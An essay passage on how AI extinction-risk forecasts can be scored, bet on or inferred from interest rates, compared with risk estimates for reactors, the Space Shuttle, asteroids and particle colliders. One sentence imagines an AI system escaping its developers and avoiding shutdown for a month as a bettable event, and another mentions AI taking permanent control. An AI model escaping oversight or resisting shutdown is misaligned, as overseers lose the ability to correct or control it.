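Brooks gives dates instead of probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they can't be wrong because the date was too early. He now considers his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark both as correct. A forecaster who had put a high probability on a Mars colony by 2036 would get a poor score for the same mistake. Brooks also has to decide which achievements fulfill a prediction. He classes some, such as taxis that drive themselves but call on remote human helpers, as different from what people had promised.

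Other academics have a forecasting record only as a group. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared AI researchers' median forecasts for specific tasks with what had happened by early 2023. By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected nine milestones and ten had occurred. The forecasts would have scored worse if every date had been 1.5 times nearer or further away. Their Brier score was 0.21 in one version of the analysis and 0.19 in another by Levermore, modestly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. The result is respectable, but a survey of the same kind eight years later gave the 2054 date for famous mathematical problems. Because the surveys are anonymous, a good or bad forecast doesn't affect any researcher's reputation.

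Before a journal publishes an academic paper, reviewers judge whether its method is sound and its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can catch a bad argument within months, whereas a forecast about 2100 can't be graded until 2100. But reviewers don't come back ten years later to check whether a paper's predictions came true. Later events also can't disprove a claim that something "could" happen, as in the *Science* paper by Yao, Hinton and Bengio.

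Narayanan and Kapoor describe forecasting as a pillar of how the safety community forms its beliefs, where the wider scientific community relies on practices such as peer review. Forecasters can score well despite bad reasoning, and a well-argued paper can pass review even if its conclusion is false. A p(doom) posted on social media has been neither scored nor reviewed. The person who posted it can partly fix this by publishing their reasoning and forecasting other questions that can be scored. An academic who writes "may" could likewise add a date and a probability, or define the word numerically, as the IPCC does with terms such as "likely".

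Making a question easier to grade can also make it less interesting. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing that year, agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy.

### Can anyone catch an exaggerated rare risk?

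Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if the first forecaster had an excellent track record, it wouldn't show that her estimate is closer to the truth. Her score depends mostly on everyday questions, so she could be slightly better at those and still overestimate the chance of rare disasters by a factor of 10,000. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

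They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. They ask how many questions each forecaster must answer before F has a 95% chance of the better score.

Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F's advantage, averaged over all questions, is around ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score, or 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck matters much more than that. They put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N questions typically strays from its expected value by √(0.1/N). For this to be clearly smaller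 than F's advantage, N has to be around:

1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ with the logarithmic score

1/ε⁶ = 10¹² with the Brier score

These rough figures leave out constant factors. Including them gives about 2 × 10⁹ and 2 × 10¹², so if anything Narayanan and Kapoor made the scoring rules look better than they are.

The result depends heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. Most of the luck comes from F happening to draw more close calls than G, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider what happens if both answer the same questions, but their set-up makes it easy to work out. On 99 questions in 100, F and G then give the same forecast and receive the same score, so all that luck cancels. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is roughly:

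N = 1.645² × variance of the difference between their scores / (average difference)²

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference per question | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Variance, different questions | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Variance, same questions | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Questions needed if different | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Questions needed if the same | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 0.8 × 10⁵ |

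About 100,000 shared questions are therefore enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those involve events with a true probability below 1%, and an organiser who knew which they were could drop the rest. G's forecasts imply that about ten of the 1,000 events will happen and F's imply about five, so counting the events that happen could plausibly show which forecaster is more accurate. Forecasting sites already compare people on shared questions. Each GJ Open competition has a leaderboard that ranks its forecasters against each other, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Answering 100,000 questions is too much for a person but not for AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that some of these systems now probably match superforecasters.

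G's exaggeration is also mild, about twofold on average. Larger ones are much easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a forecaster who says 10% each time, 29 events would be enough for the same result. So people can detect overestimates of rare events, provided they have enough rare events of the right kind.

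Forecasts of AI extinction can't be scored against a large set of similar, independent events, because no such set exists. An organiser could easily collect 300 unlikely events such as coups, bank failures and record floods, but a forecaster who was well calibrated on those might still forecast AI very badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, and whose record on elections would persuade nobody to prepare for aliens. Three hundred questions about different AI disasters would be closer to the subject, but they wouldn't be independent. If AI turns out to be easy to control, almost none of those disasters will happen, and people will have learned little more from the 300 questions than they would from a handful.

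The long wait is an equally serious problem. Suppose someone believes that AI poses a 10% risk of extinction in every decade. Humanity would have to survive for 29 decades before the probability of surviving that long fell below 5% on that view. The lack of comparable events and the long wait are much greater obstacles than any insensitivity in the scoring rules.

### Grading forecasters against one another

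Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. Forecasters win larger prizes the closer they come to that median. The organisers can pay them within weeks, even if the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

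Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same answer to the pandemic question. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing. But suppose everyone knows that one of the three always works carefully, even if they don't know which one, and that careful work leads to the same answer. The other two can then match her only by doing the work themselves.

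The method also relies on forecasters having no better guess about their colleagues than their own best estimate of the truth. In the mathematical model, a forecaster wants to be near the truth, with weight α, and near the other forecasts, with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best answer is an average of the two targets:

forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

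If she thinks the others are unbiased, both targets are the same and she reports what she believes. If she thinks their forecasts are all 10 points too low and π is nine times α, she reports 9 points less than she believes. A bigger prize makes her work harder, but it also moves her forecast closer to theirs even when she thinks they are biased.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second was scored reciprocally, competing for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the median error was about the same in the first two groups (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale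 where lower is better) and larger in the third (−0.34). On another measure, which also graded how people expressed their uncertainty, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

This is good evidence that the prospect of matching skilled forecasters makes people try harder. But the questions closed within four weeks and were about topics such as the weather. The panel had plenty of data on these topics, and a sensible amateur could expect to reach similar answers.

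Karger and colleagues acknowledge several ways forecasters could go wrong or cheat. A person who has read an obscure foreign article might ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so large teams mostly solve this problem. Anonymous teams make it harder for friends to coordinate. Forecasters with good records should be less biased, but a record on elections and oil prices can't show that a panel is unbiased about superintelligence.

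Shared bias is the serious weakness of reciprocal scoring for AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 2022 tournament used this method for its long-range questions and then published the medians, which future participants can copy with small adjustments. They also doubt that extra effort brings anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to find. A forecaster's best strategy also depends on which panel she has to match. If she privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% and has to match superforecasters, she would do best to look up their last median, 0.38%, and submit something similar. If she had to match the concerned group from the institute's 2023 study, she could report her real view.

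Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose using such methods alongside ordinary scoring. Besides giving probabilities, forecasters could predict which explanations their peers will find insightful, or which near-term questions will be most informative about a distant risk. Organisers could then put those questions to everyone with a deadline and grade the answers by what happens.

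## Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

A forecaster who exaggerates on social media usually loses nothing, but she can lose money if she has to bet on her forecast. Many people in the safety and forecasting community therefore see a willingness to bet as a sign that someone means what they say.

An ordinary bet on extinction can't work. Suppose a pessimist bets $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by 2030. She pays $100 if she is wrong, but if she is right, she won't be alive to collect. She can only lose, so she should refuse the bet even if she is 99% sure of doom.

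### A loan that falls due if the world survives

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can then spend the money before the world ends. In early 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. Under the terms Caplan sets out in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

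Since Yudkowsky must repay double, he seems to need a credence in doom of at least 50% to come out ahead on average. But money now is worth more than money in 13 years. If p is the chance of doom and r is the yearly rate, above inflation, at which a bettor discounts later money, the two sides of the bet are equal when:

100 = 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³

so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
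|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Yudkowsky expects to gain if his credence is above the break-even figure, and Caplan expects to gain if his is below it. At a real interest rate of 5.5%, Caplan could double his money by 2030 without betting. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level, and he thought they were far more likely to reach it than humanity was to die out.

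Even these figures assume that Yudkowsky will certainly pay if the world survives. If there is a 10% chance that he won't, for example because he has gone bankrupt, the break-even chance at a 2% rate falls from 35% to 28%.

Yudkowsky might also have been able to borrow elsewhere. An ordinary loan offers a pessimist the same advantage as the bet, since he won't have to repay it if the world ends first. If he borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe $129 in 2030, in 2017 dollars, and he would prefer that to Caplan's offer whatever his p(doom). So his taking the bet is evidence of a high p(doom) only if he couldn't borrow more cheaply. With $100 at stake, he may not have checked loan rates, and the terms even required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending.

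The bet also leaves out some existential catastrophes. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe him $200 even if AI had permanently taken control and left people alive.

A newer bet is more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn is in effect paying at least 19% a year above inflation. His break-even credence is at least 46% at a 2% interest rate and at least 39% at 5%, so the choice of rate matters much less than it did for Yudkowsky.

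Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but not to most people who worry about AI. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years should accept an annual interest rate only about one percentage point higher than she otherwise would. She may also want her savings and reputation intact if people survive, which she considers 90% likely. Retirement saving is just as hard to interpret. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, an essay on such wagers, points out that most people who don't save simply fail to plan ahead.

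### Why extinction markets drift towards zero

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. If a contract on an election result costs 20 cents, traders as a group think the chance is roughly 20%. A contract on human extinction would be worthless even to someone who expected extinction, because she would not be alive to spend the dollar.

The opposite contract, worth $1 if humanity survives, pays out in every future in which its owner is alive to spend the money. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% should therefore value it almost as highly as someone with a p(doom) of 0.01%, at close to $1 minus interest. Trading pushes the price of a bet on extinction towards zero whatever the traders believe, much as scoring rewards a forecaster for saying 0%.

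Markets could do better with a disaster that leaves survivors, but the price would still depend on what money is worth afterwards. Suppose traders think a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and that a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to them after it. The price would be:

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.7 cents

If the disaster instead left shops and banks working but made everyone poor, a dollar might be worth twice as much as before, and the price would be about 18 cents. A reader who took either price as a probability would badly misjudge the traders' estimate of 10%.

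### Do interest rates reflect the danger?

People who would never trade an extinction contract still decide how much to save. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that these decisions should affect interest rates. Someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save, and so does someone who expects AI to make her rich. Either expectation makes lenders scarcer, which should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). They developed the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

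Their starting point is a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an economy transformed by AI, gives 31%.

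At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real interest rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues compared this with the rates their model predicted. The model gave 2.8% if there was no chance of transformative AI, and 5.9% if such AI had a 45% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it came. A 50% chance of arrival by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points. They concluded that either powerful AI was further off than many in the safety community believed, or investors were making an enormous mistake.

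This is a serious argument against expecting transformative AI very soon, at least as investors saw things in 2022, but a much weaker one about p(doom). When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A lender who expects to be extremely rich has almost as little use for repayment as one who expects to be dead, so the rate is nearly the same whichever outcome lenders expect.

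Moderate estimates of extinction risk would also be nearly impossible to detect in interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule, a 10% chance of extinction spread over thirty years adds about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate. That rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. With movements that large, nobody could tell from the rate whether investors shared Hinton's worry or LeCun's confidence.

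Real rates have risen since then. In March 2026, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years. He thought this was still far too low for a market that expected explosive growth within 20 or 30 years. By August the rate was about 3%, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026).

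Heavy borrowing is a simpler explanation for the rise than investors belatedly expecting something dramatic from AI. Robertson reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year, while governments were borrowing heavily too. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

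In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four estimates of the long-run real interest rate during the three days around each major AI model release. The estimates had risen by roughly a percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around the releases.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) likewise found that long-term yields fell around 30 releases, mostly when forecasters on Metaculus took the release as a sign that AGI would come sooner. On a simple reading of the Ramsey rule, that news should have raised yields. In the paper's basic model, the fall would mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points per release on average. Thirty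 lasting cuts of that size would total three points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, which is remarkably high. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that don't involve extinction, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save most of their income, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

The theory has gaps. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how existential risk affects interest rates. Their best evidence concerns individuals, such as people in Malawi who saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. But people who fear a disaster they might survive could save more as a precaution, which would lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI's main benefit is new products, such as treatments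 that add decades to life, people might save now to buy them later. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) describes another way for rates to rise, in which households compete to own wealth before the technology arrives.

Investors who do expect catastrophe may also be unable to correct the price. Chow and colleagues suggested betting against government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. The kind of long-term bond fund they described would lose roughly 20% for each percentage point that rates rose, so betting against it during the rise from 1.6% to 3% would have earned about 28% before trading costs. But deficits could have caused that rise, so the profit wouldn't show that the investor was right about AI. And if extinction came suddenly, while other investors were still unworried, she would die before her bet paid off.

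### Bets on nearer events

Bettors can avoid most of these problems by choosing an event they would survive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, has such a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier essays. If judges decide that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

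At these odds Brundage needs a credence above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, to expect a gain. Marcus would expect to gain even if he thought AI had an 85% chance of succeeding, so the bet tests Brundage's confidence much more than Marcus's scepticism. The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is a poor guide to where the bet stands in December 2026, because most forecasters have badly underestimated AI since.

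People have bet larger sums on economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made in August 2026 on whether inflation-adjusted American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

The break-even probability is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%, but only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. MacAskill's side would collect in a world where people had suddenly become much richer. If each dollar were worth half as much to them then, they would need a credence of 33% to break even.

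*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if AI's effect on the world economy is dramatically good or dramatically bad by the end of 2044. Caplan also judges the result, so Karnofsky has to trust him to judge it fairly.

These bets can expose bad forecasts about how fast AI will advance, but they provide little evidence about whether people can control it. The researcher with a p(doom) of 10% got that figure by combining a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes. If Brundage wins and she raises the chance of AGI to 80%, her p(doom) rises to 16%, but the 20% stays the same because the bet didn't test it. If Marcus wins, she may have more time, but she will have learned little about whether AGI will be safe.

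A bet on a dangerous event, such as an AI system escaping its developers and avoiding shutdown for a month, would come closer to a bet on the end of the world. Even then, people could disagree about whether one escape made extinction more likely or frightened governments into preventing it.

### What a stake measures

The growth bet also shows why the size of a stake is a poor measure of belief. Ho put up $200,000 and Moll $40,000 at the same odds, but Ho may have more money, or mind losing it less.

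In a common model of caution about money, each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Under this model, someone who gives explosive growth a 25% chance should stake about 6% of her wealth on it at the odds MacAskill got. That would be $10,000 for a person with $160,000 and $100,000 for a person with $1.6 million, although both give explosive growth the same chance.

A public bet also brings attention. A campaigner might accept poor odds because an article about the bet could persuade readers that the danger is real. Her stake would then be partly an advertising cost. It would still show her commitment to the cause, but not that her stated probability is honest.

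The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who expect doom don't act on that belief in the markets. Strange Loop Canon, a blog, gives two common replies. Some say they did, and got rich by buying Nvidia shares, while others say that markets can't price something so unforeseeable. But buying Nvidia shares is a bet that AI will be profitable while investors are still alive to benefit, so someone with a p(doom) of zero could buy them for the same reason.

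Refusing to bet is even weaker evidence. A professor who calls extinction "possible" and turns down Caplan's $100 may still be sincere. She may have no spare money, dislike gambling, distrust the other person or find it distasteful to profit from a disaster. She may also hold a range of probabilities, and the Dutch book argument doesn't require her to name a single price.

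## How do other sciences put numbers on disasters that have never happened?

Nuclear engineers were once as reluctant to put a number on disaster as many AI researchers are now. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a civilian reactor could kill 3,400 people (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). But some of the experts it consulted "absolutely refused to give a number" for the chance of such an accident, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the American nuclear regulator. They thought any figure would encourage the belief that the chance could be calculated.

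Less than twenty years later, other experts did calculate a probability. Physicists, volcanologists and climate scientists have also put numbers on disasters that nobody has seen, with mixed results.

### Reactor meltdowns

The first attempts gave sceptics good reason to refuse. In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission obtained two estimates for a major reactor accident. One showed only that the accident should happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. The other was a yearly chance of between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric later claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was below one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, called that figure "nonsense", and other experts put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

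In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead what became the Reactor Safety Study. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so Rasmussen's team couldn't count past cases. But pumps, valves and power supplies fail fairly often. The team estimated how often each part failed and combined the results, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment.

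The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose a reactor has a leak that requires emergency cooling once in 1,000 years. The cooling fails if the power goes out, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, or if two pumps both fail, each with a 1 in 100 chance. If the pumps fail independently:

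P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002

P(leak without cooling, per year) = 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002

The resulting chance of a leak without cooling is one in 5 million a year. If one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the yearly chance of a leak without cooling becomes about six times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is one of the main reasons a fault tree can give too low a figure.

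Before doing much of this work, Rasmussen had expected to confirm the industry's belief that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million. The 1974 draft put it at one in 17,000 a year for each reactor, almost 60 times higher. The team also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had worried designers. The calculation changed the team's minds, which is some evidence that they weren't just using it to justify an opinion they already held.

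Critics attacked the final version, published in 1975, and the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but said that the margins of error were "greatly understated". They blamed poor data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too high. The group couldn't tell whether the overall figure was too high or too low. Lewis agreed with a television interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear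 Reactors*).

The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. If the true rate had been one in 100 per reactor-year, the chance of no core melts in that time would have been only about 5%. The operating record therefore ruled out rates much above one in 100 but couldn't distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 17,000. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure far below the limit set by the operating record.

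In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979) withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared reactors favourably with other dangers, and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing designs and deciding which accidents deserved most attention. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had warned about that type of accident, though it had not predicted the exact sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed.

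The later record is harder to interpret. By the end of 2021, the world's reactors had run for over 19,000 reactor-years and had ten core-damage accidents, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, which counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting analysed past core melts and calculated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, there should have been about one such accident by the end of 2021, and the chance of ten or more would be under one in a million.

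But Rasmussen's team studied two American light-water reactors, while the ten accidents include the one at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different design. American light-water reactors have had one core melt in over 4,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate of one in 17,000 per reactor-year gives roughly a 20% chance of at least one in that time, so the American record is compatible with his rate and with one several times higher. It is also compatible with the position the industry's research institute took after the Lewis review. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the institute argued that Rasmussen's results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

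### The Space Shuttle

NASA also tried fault trees in the 1960s, but backed away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency how likely such a loss had been. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

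Past flights gave some support to the higher estimates. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. With better designs and special care with parts, a failure rate just below 1 in 100 seemed achievable. NASA officials argued instead that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

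The space shuttles flew 135 times before they were retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, that chance was below one in a million. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA's analysts later estimated the risk on those at about 1 in 10.

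The managers' number was as precise as the engineers', and both groups knew the machine, but only the higher figure could be traced to rockets that had failed.

### Large asteroids

Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by extending a pattern from smaller ones. Small rocks hit the Earth often enough for people to count them, and the number of impacts falls fairly steadily as size increases. Suppose that rocks at least 20 metres across, about the size of the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, arrive once every 60 years. Suppose also that the frequency falls in proportion to diameter raised to the power 2.3. An asteroid 10 kilometres across is 500 times as wide, so the average wait for one is:

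60 years × 500^2.3 ≈ 97 million years

This is about one in 100 million a year, but the answer is sensitive to the power. With a power of 2.1 the wait would be 28 million years, and with 2.5 it would be 335 million.

Astronomers can check the rate they extrapolate from small impacts against other evidence. They can count craters on the Moon, whose surface preserves billions of years of impacts, and they can count asteroids through telescopes. The Earth also has at least one crater from an asteroid of about the right size, which struck 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs. These sources agree well enough to rule out a rate hundreds of times higher or lower.

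Astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre and calculated their orbits. None of these asteroids is due to hit the Earth in the next century, so the danger to people alive today is lower than the long-run average.

The chance that an impact would kill everyone is much less certain, because no human society has lived through one. This part of the estimate depends on models of dust, darkness and failed harvests, and on guesses about how people would cope.

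### Particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, particles that ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

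The physicists had no earlier disasters to count, so they counted natural collisions that should have caused the disaster if such collisions were dangerous. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimated in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that cosmic-ray iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

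The argument is strongest for another imagined disaster, in which a collision makes empty space itself collapse into a different state. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe from which the effects could have reached us. That limits the risk from RHIC to roughly:

2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

For strangelets the comparison is weaker. One created on the Moon would move so fast that it would probably break up, whereas one created by two beams meeting head-on might be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how easily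 such collisions can make strangelets. The limit for ten years of RHIC came to 2 in 100 million.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) did not dispute that the experiment was probably safe. If current theory is right, he wrote, the risk is exactly zero. He objected to what the physicists had concluded from these limits. A limit shows only that the risk is no higher than a certain figure, and people who want to rely on it alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

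With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means up to 120 expected deaths. Officials would hardly have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Using their most cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues could rule out only risks above about 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their paper, that limit was 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error".

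Dar and colleagues had also claimed that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But over that period, a risk limit of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to about 1, so their evidence was compatible with the collider probably destroying the Earth in that time.

Adrian Kent later noticed that even the limits based on the Moon's survival were too low. They correspond to a danger at which cosmic rays would have produced an average of one deadly strangelet during the Moon's existence, leaving it a 37% chance of surviving by luck. Ruling out a danger with 95% confidence requires an average of three, because the chance of survival is then e⁻³, or about 5%. This makes the limits three times as high.

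Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They relied mainly on theory, since several well-supported arguments would all have to be wrong for a dangerous strangelet to appear. They added that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it depends mainly on the physicists' confidence in their theory rather than on evidence from the Moon. The change also came late, because by Adrian Kent's account the government had already approved the experiment, partly on the strength of the first version.

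### When the argument itself may be wrong

Collider physicists have given some of the smallest probabilities in science. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the safety of Europe's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Readers can reasonably ask how sure anyone can be of the reasoning behind such a small number.

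Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this question into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall chance is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)
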